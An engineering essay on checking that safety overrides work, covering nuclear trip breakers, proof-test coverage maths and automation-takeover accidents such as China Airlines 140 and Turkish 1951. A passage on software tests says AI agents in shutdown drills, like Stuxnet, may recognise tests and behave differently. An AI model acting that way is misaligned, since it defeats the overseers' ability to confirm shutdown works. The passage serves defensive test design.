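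According to NRC's *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*, item II.D.3 of the post-accident action plan called on all plants to provide position indication in the control room for the reactor cooling system's relief and safety valves. The agency clarified the item in NUREG-0737 and issued requirements. The recommendation behind the item allowed plants to install either a reliable direct position indicator or a reliable flow detector. Some plants used acoustic sensors as the main indication and temperature sensors as the backup.

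How much of this equipment a plant needs remains debatable. One owner sought permission to run with a single working indication system per valve, arguing that losing one redundant system was not a safety concern while the other worked. The BWR Owners' Group, which represents owners of boiling-water reactors, reviewed the benefits of a separate indication system and sought looser rules in *Regulatory Relaxation for the Post Accident SRV Position Indication System* (2004).

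The NRC's commissioners approved the current policy on digital safety systems in May 2023. Under the policy, the main control room should have displays and manual controls that are unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. An operator should be able to use them to start the most important safety functions by hand and watch the related readings. For today's water-cooled reactors, these functions include stopping the nuclear reaction, removing heat, keeping enough water in the reactor and sealing the containment building.

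Under the NRC guidance, the manual controls should join the safety equipment downstream of anything the common fault could affect, which matches the path drawing for the cooling-water valve. Otherwise the operator's command would still have to pass through the failed system. The separate displays and controls need not be hardwired or meet the full standard for safety equipment, but the applicant must show that people can carry out the manual actions reliably. An applicant may also propose another arrangement that is comparably safe.

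The policy has a narrower purpose than its wording may suggest, because the guidance uses "common-cause failure" to mean a failure from a hidden design defect. A display that satisfies the policy could still share an engineering account with the safety system, which matters if the concern is an intruder. The rules may also change soon, since an executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale.

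### Checking that a circuit is dead

A maintenance worker can be killed if the override keeping a machine off fails. Before anyone works on the machine, staff cut off its energy sources and lock the switches or valves in place. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires an authorised employee to verify that the isolation worked before work starts. Locking a breaker's handle does not satisfy this requirement, because the worker may have locked the wrong breaker or a second source may still feed the machine.

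For electrical work, a qualified person must test the exposed parts and look for voltage from another circuit. Above 600 volts, the rules also require checking the tester immediately before and after the test, because a broken tester gives the same reading as a dead circuit. If the tester responds to a known live source both before and after it reads zero on the circuit, a faulty tester is unlikely to explain the zero. Without the second check, the tester could have failed between the first check and the test.

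No one checked Salem's trip light this way for eight days. An unlit light would have been much better evidence if someone had recently seen it come on with the valve in the tripped position.

DOE adds a verifier, who identifies each component again from the drawings and labels after the first worker has attached the locks and tags. DOE advises keeping contact between the two to a minimum so that the verifier does not adopt the first worker's mistake. Because they use the same drawings, however, both may still accept the wrong breaker if a drawing shows it.

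### When two channels share a cause

Suppose each of two channels misses a failed override 1 time in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that 10% of each channel's misses come from a cause that defeats the other as well, such as a shared power supply or the same wrong calibration procedure. Engineers call this a beta-factor model:

chance that both miss = (shared part × miss rate) + (unshared part × miss rate)²

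With these numbers, the chance that both channels miss a failed override is (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)², or 0.001081. That is about 1 in 900, roughly eleven times the chance if the channels were fully independent. Out of a million failed overrides, both channels would miss about 1,081, and the shared cause would account for about 1,000 of those.

The next table repeats the sum for other shares, and for a third channel that the same cause would also defeat.

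| Share of misses with a common cause | Both of two channels miss | All three channels miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 900 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When 10% of a channel's failures are shared with the others, adding a third channel hardly helps. Cutting that share to 1% makes two channels more than five times less likely to fail together. An engineer who can afford only one improvement will therefore usually gain more by removing something the channels have in common. For example, a limit switch is better paired with an acoustic sensor than with a second switch of the same model, because the same technician may adjust both switches from the same instructions.

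Evidence on the real share is thin. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026), prepared by Idaho National Laboratory, collects several counts from US nuclear plants. Brookhaven National Laboratory identified 97 digital failure events from January 2005 to May 2016 and classed 18 as potential or confirmed common-cause failures. In one, at the Oconee plant in 2011, an incorrect torque value kept containment isolation valves from closing. EPRI evaluated 322 events from 1987 to 2006 and found a defect common to redundant channels in 27 of the 49 events in safety systems and 77 of the 273 in other systems.

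None of these proportions can directly replace the 10% in the example. Two channels may contain the same defect without failing at the same time, and EPRI found no case in which a common-cause failure disabled a whole safety system. The data also cover failures much better than successes. Still, more than half of the safety-system events involved a common defect, so an engineer would need a good reason to assume a share of zero.

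Poor records make the share harder to estimate. The NRC report lists the cause as unknown for 433 of 489 hardware-related events and 109 of 178 software-related events in a separate industry database. When the cause of one channel's failure is unknown, nobody can tell whether the other channel has the same fault.

### False alarms and new points of attack

Adding a second channel increases false alarms. Suppose a plant uses an override 1,000 times and it fails five times. A channel that wrongly indicates failure after 1 in 100 successful overrides produces about 10 false alarms. If the plant adds a second channel with the same error rate and sounds an alarm whenever either one indicates failure, there will be about 20 false alarms, compared with five real failures. Operators may well start to ignore the alarms.

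If both channels must indicate failure before the alarm sounds, false alarms almost disappear, but about 1 failure in 50 goes undetected, twice as many as with one channel. A majority vote among three channels reduces false alarms to about 1 in 3,400 successes and misses to about 1 in 3,400 failures. These figures hold only if the channels' errors are unrelated. If 10% of each channel's errors had a cause common to all three, at least 1 failure in 1,000 would go undetected.

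Liptak (2009), in *What Caused the Three Mile Island Accident?*, recommends backup and voting sensors so that operators can trust their alarms. He also proposes a limit switch on the relief valve and an alarm when the valve's status conflicts with the signal sent to it. Because this alarm sounds only when the two disagree, it adds little to a crowded panel. It needs a delay long enough for the valve to move, and it should not depend on the controller whose output it checks.

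A conflict alarm might have helped at Salem because, if someone did press "trip", the misadjusted switch did not match the command from that moment on. The alarm would not have sounded at Ginna, where nobody had sent a command and the faulty switch still matched the valve's intended state.

Some plants decided against another indicator. Instead of adding a control room light for the latched state, Sequoyah put a "hold for 10 seconds" reminder by the switch and a large instruction sign near the valve, and had staff check the valve every shift. Trager considered this adequate and noted an opinion that the control room might already have too many indicators. This is a reasonable choice for a standby pump backed up by electric pumps, but it would be a poor one for a valve that has to close within seconds.

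A new sensor raises the most concern as a point of attack when it connects to the plant's network or can act on the equipment. One of EPRI's events illustrates the risk of letting a monitoring feature act on equipment, although it involved a design flaw and no attacker. The only potential system-level common-cause failure that EPRI linked to software in a safety system came from an automatic self-test. Under certain conditions, the test could have blocked the signals that start emergency cooling, though operators could still have intervened manually.

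A sensor that only measures avoids most of this trouble. A flow meter strapped to the outside of the cooling-water pipe, with its own battery and dial, cannot move the valve or give an intruder a way into the controller. But it raises no alarm, so somebody has to read it after every attempt to close the valve.

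## Testing the override before it is needed

A flow meter strapped to a cooling-water pipe can show that a valve has closed, but only after someone tries to close it. A valve left open all year looks the same whether it works or has seized, so an operator may discover a months-old fault during an emergency. A proof test lets the operator find the fault earlier, at a time when a failure does little harm.

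### From the switch to the water

For the cooling-water valve, an end-to-end proof test could go like this:

1. Write down the expected physical result and its limits. For example, the flow should drop from 40 litres per second to less than 0.1 within 20 seconds of the click.
2. Note the condition of the equipment before anyone cleans, oils or moves it.
3. Operate the real switch, which here means the screen and the account that an operator would use in an emergency.
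4. Read the result from an independent measurement, such as the flow meter. Write down what the ordinary display shows at the same moment.
5. Time the response, from the click to the fall in flow.
6. Restore the system. Reopen the valve, remove the test equipment and undo any temporary settings.
7. Have a second person confirm the restoration at the equipment.

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, say that a written procedure must give the expected action and response time, and a clear standard for passing. They also want staff to record the results "as found" and "as left", and to note whether the equipment would have worked in a real emergency. Response times are worth comparing from test to test. A valve that closes in 12 seconds one year, 15 the next and 19 the year after has passed three times against a 20-second limit, but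 it will probably fail soon.

The second reading in step 4 takes almost no effort, and if the override fails the test, that reading shows whether the display would have revealed the failure. Staff can also create a failure on purpose by locking off the motor's breaker while the valve is open and then clicking "close". The screen should still show "open". If it changes to "closed", the status reflects the command rather than the valve's actual position.

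### Full, partial and simulated tests

A full test moves the valve through its whole travel and stops the water. At many plants that means stopping production, which costs money and adds the risks of a shutdown and a restart.

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, describe partial tests that move a shutdown valve through only the first 15 or 20% of its travel. Such a test can show that the valve is not stuck without disturbing the process, but it cannot show whether the valve would close fully and seal. It may also bypass part of the fallback channel. If an add-on device moves the valve, the test can succeed even though the pilot valve that the real override depends on has failed.

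In a simulated test, staff feed an artificial reading or command into the controller and check its output. This lets them imitate conditions they don't want to create for real, such as an overfull tank. If the test doesn't include moving the valve, it provides evidence only about the controller and its program.

A test's coverage is the share of hidden faults it reveals. In *Safety*, a trade article, Merten (2025) describes coverage as often misunderstood. One way to estimate it is to list the ways the equipment can fail. Suppose that 60% of the cooling-water valve's hidden faults leave it stuck, 10% make it close too slowly, and 30% let water leak through after closing. A full-stroke test that relies on a position switch would find the first two kinds but miss the leaks, so its coverage is 70%. Adding the flow meter could bring coverage close to 100%.

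In *Testing and Maintenance*, Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the coverage of a partial test by multiplying the share of faults it could reveal by the chance that its announced result is true. If a test could reveal 80% of faults but its result is reliable only 90% of the time, its coverage is 72%. They add that manufacturers sometimes suggest a coverage figure for their own equipment, which plants may need to check against their test conditions.

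Full test coverage is often not achievable. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says this is partly because a test would destroy some components, such as canisters of explosion-suppressing powder, and in other cases would expose workers to toxic material or high pressure.

### The chance that a fault is waiting

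Suppose that hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ per hour, and that a test every T hours finds and repairs all of them. The chance that a fault is present t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt). When λt is small (below about 0.1), this is close to λt. The chance therefore climbs in nearly a straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next, and its average is half the final value:

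average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT ÷ 2

If an override has 2 failures per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that it is unavailable because of an undetected failure is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.9%. NRC staff have used the same kind of calculation for reactor trip breakers to find an acceptable test frequency from failure rates and an availability goal.

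If the test has coverage C, the faults it misses can stay hidden until someone overhauls or replaces the equipment after L hours. Rausand and Lundteigen add the two groups together:

average ≈ C × λT ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × λL ÷ 2

With 70% coverage and ten years until replacement, the faults that the test can find contribute about 0.6% and those it cannot find about 2.6%, for a total of 3.2%. The international standards sort safety functions into four levels by this average. A figure of 0.9% falls in the second level and 3.2% in the first, the lowest, so an engineer who assumed a perfect test would overstate the protection by one level.

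| Test programme for the same valve | Average chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Yearly, finds every fault | 0.9% |
| Yearly, finds 70%, replacement after ten years | 3.2% |
| Monthly, finds 70%, replacement after ten years | 2.7% |
| Yearly, finds 70%, replacement after five years | 1.9% |
| Yearly, finds 90%, replacement after ten years | 1.7% |

Testing twelve times as often helps much less than raising coverage from 70% to 90%, because extra tests don't reduce the 2.6% that comes from faults the tests can't reveal. With yearly tests and ten years until replacement, these faults make up more than half of the total when coverage is below about 91%. They also accumulate, so by the end of the tenth year the chance that the valve has one is about 5%, even if it has passed every test.

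Frequent partial tests are more useful when a full test backs them up. If the plant keeps a yearly full test that finds every fault and adds a partial test every two months that finds 80% of faults, the average falls from 0.9% to about 0.3%. The plant could instead keep the average at 0.9% and extend the time between full tests to a little over four years. Rausand and Lundteigen describe both uses, the first to improve safety and the second to cut costs.

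### Two ways to open a breaker at Salem

These formulas treat the override as a single path. In February 1983, Unit 1 at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey twice failed to shut down automatically. The first failure went unnoticed because a second path shut the reactor down.

Power for the mechanisms that held up the control rods ran through two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods into the core. Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage device released a latch when it lost power, and the shunt device opened the breaker when it received power. The automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage device, while the manual trip operated both.

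On 22 February the reactor was starting up, at 20% power, when part of the plant's electrical supply failed and the water level in the steam generators fell quickly. The automatic system signalled a trip, but both undervoltage devices jammed and both breakers stayed closed. About three seconds later an operator who had seen the falling levels shut down the reactor, and the rods dropped. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the two failures, explains that investigators focused on the reasons for the manual trip and missed the breaker failure.

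After the plant restarted, the automatic signal failed in the same way on 25 February, at 12% power. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor by hand, too long for anyone to mistake the shutdown for an automatic one. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued the same day, still described the cause of the 22 February shutdown as impossible to determine, because the manual and automatic signals had been almost simultaneous. According to Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, the plant's owner discovered the 22 February failure a day later, when questions from the NRC led it to re-examine the computer's printout of events.

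The rods' fall on 22 February showed that at least one device had opened at least one breaker, but not which device. A test of the manual switch that operates both devices at once has the same weakness, because it will succeed until both have failed. The NRC therefore ordered plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage device independently of the shunt device, in most cases within 24 hours. *Corrective Action Program Related to Reactor Trip Breaker Failures* (1983), by Salem's owner, PSE&G, introduced a procedure to check that each manual switch could operate each device on its own.

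However, PSE&G had already been testing the devices separately at Salem, the undervoltage devices every two months and the shunt devices every week. After an undervoltage device at the second reactor failed in service in January, staff cleaned and lubricated those at the first. Both of the first reactor's breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together. The formula assumes that a suitable test will always reveal an existing fault, but a sticky latch can release during a test and jam two days later.

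Poor maintenance was a large part of the problem. Dircks lists dirt, wear and poor lubrication among the likely causes and reports that the breakers had received no regular preventive maintenance since installation. The manufacturer, Westinghouse, had recommended such maintenance in 1974 after a similar failure at the Robinson plant. NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983) describes trip breaker failures reported at two San Onofre reactors in March 1983.

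Soon after the second failure at Salem, staff lubricated all but one of the failed devices, and nobody could make those devices fail again. The remaining one was damaged before anyone could inspect it. Step 2 of the proof test comes before any cleaning or oiling so that evidence of a fault isn't lost.

NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) called for the automatic signal to operate the shunt device as well as the undervoltage device at all pressurised-water reactors with breakers of this kind. Because either device can then complete the automatic trip, a successful trip no longer shows that the undervoltage device works, so staff still have to test each device alone. The letter also called for plants to understand the cause of every unscheduled shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting.

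### Thirty tests without a failure

If an override fails with probability p each time, it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An override that fails one time in ten would still pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time. Setting (1 − p)³⁰ equal to 5% gives a p of about 9.5%, so after 30 tests without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 10%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests, provided none failed.

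Salem's new undervoltage devices each passed 25 tests at the manufacturer and 10 more after installation. On that evidence alone, a device's failure rate could still be as high as about 8%. To support a rate as low as 0.9%, one device would need to pass about 340 tests without a failure, which would take 340 years at one test a year.

Plants can gather evidence faster by pooling similar equipment. Green and Bell give an example with 750 devices observed for ten years, in which 14 dangerous failures imply a rate of about 2 per ten million hours. They consider simple division adequate for more than ten failures and recommend a statistical method such as chi-squared for fewer. The pooled devices must be of the same type and work under the same conditions, because the failure rate of valves in clean water is little guide to that of valves in salt water.

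The tests also have to resemble an emergency. The new devices at Salem were clean and freshly lubricated when they passed, but the NRC's initial investigation had found that all the likely causes of the February failures were related to age. Ten tests at half-hour intervals cannot show how a latch will behave after a year of collecting dust. Testing an old device may not reveal the problem either. One that PSE&G's laboratory examined had visible wear, burrs and dirt, yet it released every time.

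PSE&G later committed to operating a breaker 2,000 times on a test bench, half of them with the undervoltage device. A thousand operations without a failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.3%, and could expose wear from repeated use. They would still provide little evidence about the effects of dust or old lubricant.

### Harm done by testing

The valves that kept emergency feedwater from Three Mile Island's steam generators may have been left closed after a test. Marsh says staff failed to reset an isolation valve correctly after testing the system a few days before the accident. The President's Commission did not settle how the valves came to be closed. Running the reactor with them closed violated its operating licence.

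If the test left the valves closed, a check meant to show that the backup supply was ready had disabled it. A second person inspecting the valves right afterwards could have caught the mistake. If somebody closed them later, that inspection would have been too early to help, and only a routine look at the valves or their two indicator lights would have caught it. Testing the pumps again would not necessarily have revealed the closed valves unless the test measured water reaching the steam generators.

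A restoration error contributed to a much larger accident at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London. A petrol tank there had a level gauge and a separate switch that was supposed to stop filling if the level rose too high. The switch had a test lever that had to be padlocked in its working position. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the British regulators' account, the maintenance contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and did not fit it. After periodic tests, they left the lever either in the position that disabled the switch or free to fall into it.

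At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while the tank was filling. The high-level switch did not respond, and petrol began to overflow at about 5:37. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded shortly after six. Over 40 people were injured, but nobody died. A successful test of the switch could not have prevented this, because the danger came from how people left the switch after testing it. A second person checking the switch would have needed to know what the padlock was for.

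Restoration errors limit what frequent testing can achieve. If one test in 100 leaves the valve disabled until the next test, the override is unavailable at least 1% of the time, however often staff test it. If a second person catches nine out of ten of these errors, that minimum falls to 0.1%.

Testing can also wear equipment out. Dircks considers wear from frequent use the most probable cause of the undervoltage devices' failure at Salem. PSE&G responded by testing those devices monthly instead of every two months. If use was wearing them out, the extra tests risked adding to the wear, although better lubrication should have reduced it. PSE&G also cut the shunt tests from weekly to monthly. Together, the changes reduced each main breaker's routine test operations from nearly five a month to two.

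Some tests put the override out of service while they last. If a test takes four hours, it adds 4 ÷ T to the average chance that the override is unavailable. More frequent tests reduce the time that faults stay hidden but increase this downtime. The total is lowest when the two contributions are equal:

T = √(2 × 4 ÷ λ)

For a valve with 2 hidden failures per million hours and a test that finds them all, the best interval between tests is 2,000 hours, or about twelve weeks. The override is then unavailable about 0.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for monthly tests and 0.9% for yearly ones. Between full tests, small test signals sent during normal operation can sometimes provide evidence that the override still works without taking it out of service.

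### When the software changes

The λT ÷ 2 formula suits parts that break or wear out at a roughly constant rate. A software defect is present from installation and causes trouble when the right conditions arise. Repeating a test with the same inputs every year may reveal a worn valve, but it adds little evidence about an unchanged program.

If an update changes how the program handles the "close" command, 30 clean tests of the old version don't show that the new one works, though they still provide some evidence about the motor and the valve. Staff should record the program version and settings with each result, and repeat the end-to-end test after any change to the fallback channel. That includes changes to networks and user accounts, since an operator who loses permission to click "close" can no longer use the override.

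A test can also mislead when the software behaves differently under test. Rausand and Lundteigen's definition of a perfect test requires the same conditions as a real demand. Many tests don't meet this standard, for innocent reasons. Staff may run them at night, when the network is quiet, or use a test mode that skips part of the program. Malicious software can exploit the difference between a test and a real demand, much as Stuxnet's code left the valves working until its attack began.

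A thousand passes under conditions that a program can recognise are evidence only about those conditions, so repeating the same kind of test does not help. Shutdown drills for AI agents have the same problem. Staff can make a test harder to recognise by using the ordinary switch, leaving test mode off and varying the time and the plant's operating conditions, provided that everyone who could be hurt knows about the test. They still cannot be sure that the program has no other way to recognise it. A hand wheel that works independently of the controller would let the operator close the cooling-water valve whatever the program does, and staff could test the wheel by turning it and watching the flow.

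## Confirming that the automation has given up control

On many motorised valves, the hand wheel disengages as soon as the motor starts. An operator could therefore close a cooling-water valve by hand and see the flow stop, but the controller could still reopen it. To confirm an override, the operator also has to find out which automatic functions can still move the equipment.

### Holding the controls without having control

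Much of the research on this problem concerns airliners, where several automatic functions work at once. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the autothrottle sets engine thrust, and a trim system changes the angle of the tailplane so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling the controls. Each function has its own modes, which are the rules it can follow, such as "hold this altitude". Short labels at the top of each pilot's main screen show the active modes.

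Switching off one function may leave others running. After a pilot disconnects the autopilot to fly by hand, the autothrottle can still be setting the thrust. In some partly automated cars, a firm turn of the steering wheel cancels the automatic steering but leaves the cruise control on. The driver feels the wheel come free and may reasonably think the whole system is off.

Switching a function off doesn't undo what it has already done. If the trim system has tilted the tailplane a long way, the tailplane stays tilted after the pilot disconnects the system.

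*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes two forms of mode confusion: being wrong about which mode is active, and misunderstanding what that mode does. A clearer label can correct the first error but not necessarily the second.

### Why modes change without a command

Many automatic mode changes are part of the design. When an aircraft reaches its selected altitude, the system has to switch from the climb mode to one that holds the altitude. Others protect the aircraft. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 selects too steep a climb and the speed drops too far, the system switches to a mode that restores the speed, and the rate of climb can change sharply.

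The same action can also have different effects at different moments. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how this contributed to an Airbus crash at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previous target, which also activated a descent mode that reduced the engines to idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

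Touching the controls can change a mode instead of disconnecting the automation. On the 737-300, pulling the control column during an automatic climb could put the autopilot into a mode that held the resulting rate of climb. Rosenkrans describes two accidental mode changes from pilots' reports. In one, a first officer switched off altitude hold while cleaning the autopilot panel with a wet wipe, and the aircraft climbed about 300 feet too high. In the other, the mode changed after turbulence from another aircraft. Neither pilot noticed the change, and they ended up about 70 degrees off course.

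Woods and Sarter (1998) find in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* that automation surprises are most likely when the automation acts without a recent instruction, its users don't fully understand it, and it gives weak feedback. They add that crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the display. By then there may be little time to correct it.

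### What pilots knew about their own automation

Sarter and Woods first surveyed 887 airline pilots who flew the 737-300. Of the 135 (15%) who replied, about two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand. Because so few replied, pilots who had bad experiences may be overrepresented. But the researchers also watched ten crews in training and saw the same kinds of difficulty in the later sessions.

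They then tested 20 pilots on an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had experience with this type of cockpit, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. Before take-off, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers towards take-off thrust, so if a pilot only pulls them back, they may move forward again.

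Sixteen of the 20 participants described pulling back the levers, reversing the thrust and braking, but did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked about it directly, three realised they had missed a step. The other four had included the disconnection from the start, but one of them did not know why it was necessary.

Later in the flight, the researchers asked the pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's guidance signals. Three pilots knew all three methods, and seven knew none. Some suggested pressing the approach button again, which would have had no effect. In a real flight, a pilot who needed to turn away from another aircraft could have lost time trying this.

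The take-off result shows only what pilots said they would do. With the levers pushing against their hands, some might have held them back or remembered the disconnect button. Other evidence suggests that the problem also occurs in actual flying. Rosenkrans cites a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. Eleven of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path, although the display showed every change as usual.

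These studies are more than 30 years old, so their percentages may not apply to today's cockpits. They are still useful for designing a takeover procedure because they show that experienced people can operate a system daily without knowing how to take back control from it.

### China Airlines 140: the pilot against the autopilot

On 26 April 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996) found that the first officer accidentally activated the go lever, which selects "go-around", the mode for abandoning a landing and climbing away. Thrust increased and the aircraft rose above its intended path.

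The captain noticed the mode and told the first officer to disengage it, but it stayed on. The crew then engaged the autopilots. On the captain's instructions, the first officer kept pushing the control wheel forward to bring the aircraft down to the runway. The wheel moved the elevators, the hinged panels at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot was set to climb, so it countered the push by tilting the whole tailplane in the nose-up direction as far as it would go.

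After about half a minute the crew disconnected the autopilots, but the tailplane stayed close to its extreme position. The captain took over and met far more resistance than expected. A protective function then raised the thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. Only seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1994).

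The crew apparently believed that a firm push would overcome the autopilot. The mode label showed "go-around", and a scale beside the trim wheel showed the tailplane's position, but no alarm warned that the pilot and the autopilot were working against each other. Reading out the active mode before pushing would have exposed the error. The crew also needed to check the trim scale after the autopilot disconnected, because the aircraft was still almost uncontrollable even though "autopilot off" was true by then.

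FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese investigators faulted the design of the flight-control computers and the airline's training. Airbus had already offered a modification that would disconnect the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode, but China Airlines had not yet installed it on this aircraft.

### Turkish Airlines 1951: the levers that came back

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. The first officer was flying with the right-hand autopilot on, while the captain doubled as instructor and a third pilot observed. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), the left-hand radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false reading of −8 feet. The autothrottle used that reading and switched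 to a mode meant for the last moments before touchdown, reducing the engines to idle and keeping them there.

The crew knew that the left altimeter was malfunctioning. Dekker (2009) argues in *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* that they had good reason to think the fault did not matter, because the right-hand autopilot had its own altimeter. Their manuals did not mention that the autothrottle always used the left one.

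The display correctly showed "RETARD", but the same word stood for both an ordinary descent mode, after which pilots could move the levers by hand, and the landing mode, in which the autothrottle would pull them back. Idle thrust also suited the crew at first, because they needed to descend and slow down. Dekker calculates that the aircraft slowed for 100 seconds, and that the crew wanted this for the first 70. In the last 30 seconds, while they were finishing a checklist, the speed fell below their target of 144 knots.

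At 460 feet the control columns began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. Within a second someone, probably the first officer, started pushing the thrust levers forward. The captain called "I have" to take over, and the first officer probably let go. The autothrottle then moved the levers from about halfway back to idle in roughly one second.

A crew member then disconnected the autothrottle, but the levers stayed at idle for another seven seconds. Full thrust came nine seconds after the warning, when the aircraft had already stalled. Dekker's earlier timeline puts full thrust several seconds sooner, but the Dutch Safety Board's later reconstruction from the flight recorder is probably more reliable. The aircraft needed 500 to 800 feet to recover and had at most 450. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

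The autothrottle's pull directly accounts for only a small part of the delay, because for most of that time the autothrottle was off and nobody was moving the levers. The crew would have noticed the original problem if they had glanced at the airspeed during the checklist. Once the takeover began, the useful check was whether the levers had stayed forward. A pilot who kept a hand on them would have felt them return, and could have pushed them forward again after the disconnection. Simulator tests showed that the crew could have recovered by applying full thrust immediately after the warning.

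The Dutch Safety Board blames the altimeter, an incorrect recovery and poor monitoring of the airspeed. Dekker objects that people are bad at noticing when an expected change does not happen, and that telling pilots to watch more closely leaves the technical weakness in place. Both can be right, and the Board itself criticised the written recovery procedure for giving too little guidance on an autothrottle that works against the pilot.

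### USS John S. McCain: steering at another station

The destroyer USS John S. McCain was entering busy waters near Singapore before dawn on 21 August 2017. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage both steering and speed, and ordered the crew to move the speed control to a second console, the lee helm. While doing this on the touch screens, the crew accidentally moved the steering there as well.

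The helmsman turned the wheel, got no response and reported a loss of steering. The operator at the lee helm did not know that steering control had moved to that station. The rudder returned to the centre, and the ship began to turn left. When the captain ordered a lower speed, the lee helm operator at first slowed only the left propeller shaft, because the two throttle controls were not linked, and this tightened the turn. About three minutes after the report, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC, and ten sailors died.

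The US Navy's report concluded that the ship had never physically lost its steering. The screens showed which station had control, but nobody recognised what had happened. If each station had read aloud which controls it held, the crew would probably have found the steering quickly. A small movement of the wheel at the lee helm would have confirmed that steering was there. The helmsman's attempt to steer was also a valid test, but the crew concluded from it that the steering had failed, although a transfer to another console would have produced the same result.

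The steering was in a backup mode that let one station take control without confirmation from the other. The NTSB listed this mode as a contributing factor, alongside poor training and inadequate procedures. A mode that required confirmation from both stations would have made an accidental transfer much less likely.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302: the automation off, the wheel too heavy

Disconnecting the automation does not guarantee that a person can do its work manually. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa with a faulty sensor for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor's false reading made an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly trim the nose down. The crew correctly identified a trim problem and used the cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the tailplane.

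The cutout worked. The Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report describes a third automatic nose-down command that did not move the tailplane. The crew then had to trim with a hand wheel connected to the tailplane by cables. The first officer tried the wheel and told the captain it was not working.

The wheel was probably intact, but air pressure on the tail made it too hard to turn. The tailplane was still tilted nose-down, the pilots were pulling hard on their control columns, and the aircraft was flying faster than its 340-knot limit, with the engines still at take-off thrust. For the same angles, the load on the tail grows roughly with the square of the airspeed, so it is about 85% greater at 340 knots than at 250.

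Near the end, the recorder shows two brief nose-up trim inputs from the pilots' electric switches, which implies that the crew had restored power to the trim motor. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. On earlier 737s, one of the two cutout switches stopped only automatic trim commands and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch stopped both, so the crew could not restore their own electric trim without also restoring MCAS's control of the motor.

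Here the crew's belief about the automation was right, and the trim indicator would have supported it. They had not checked whether the fallback, turning the trim wheel by hand, would work at that speed and load. In its guidance after an earlier MAX crash, Boeing mentioned that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the load before switching it off. This crew trimmed partly back, but not far enough. The US and Ethiopian investigators later disagreed about how much the crew's handling of thrust and trim had contributed.

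### Nogales: two consoles with different lever settings

The Predator B is an uncrewed aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground. Early on 25 April 2006, one was on a US border patrol flight near Nogales, Arizona, when the pilot's console froze. The pilot switched control to a second, nearly identical console next to it, which had been operating the camera.

A lever on the second console adjusted the lens opening when the camera operator was using it, and its middle position locked the setting. When the pilot used the console, the same position cut off fuel to the engine. The lever was in that position when control moved to the second console, so the engine stopped.

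The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not realise why, and shut down the ground transmitter to start the aircraft's automatic lost-link routine, in which it should have climbed and flown a set course. Without engine power it could not climb, and it crashed. No one was hurt.

The pilot believed that the new console would continue where the old one had stopped. The physical levers' positions were plain to see, but the new console's lever did not show the state of the engine until the transfer gave it control of the fuel. The checklist called for matching the two sets of controls before switching, which would have revealed the mismatch. The NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist as the main cause. A better design could also have blocked the transfer until the levers matched.

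### A takeover procedure

These accidents suggest a sequence that also works for pumps, valves and other industrial equipment:

1. **Prepare the fallback channel.** Match the settings of the two consoles, and relieve any heavy load while powered controls still work. Skip this step if the automation is causing immediate harm.
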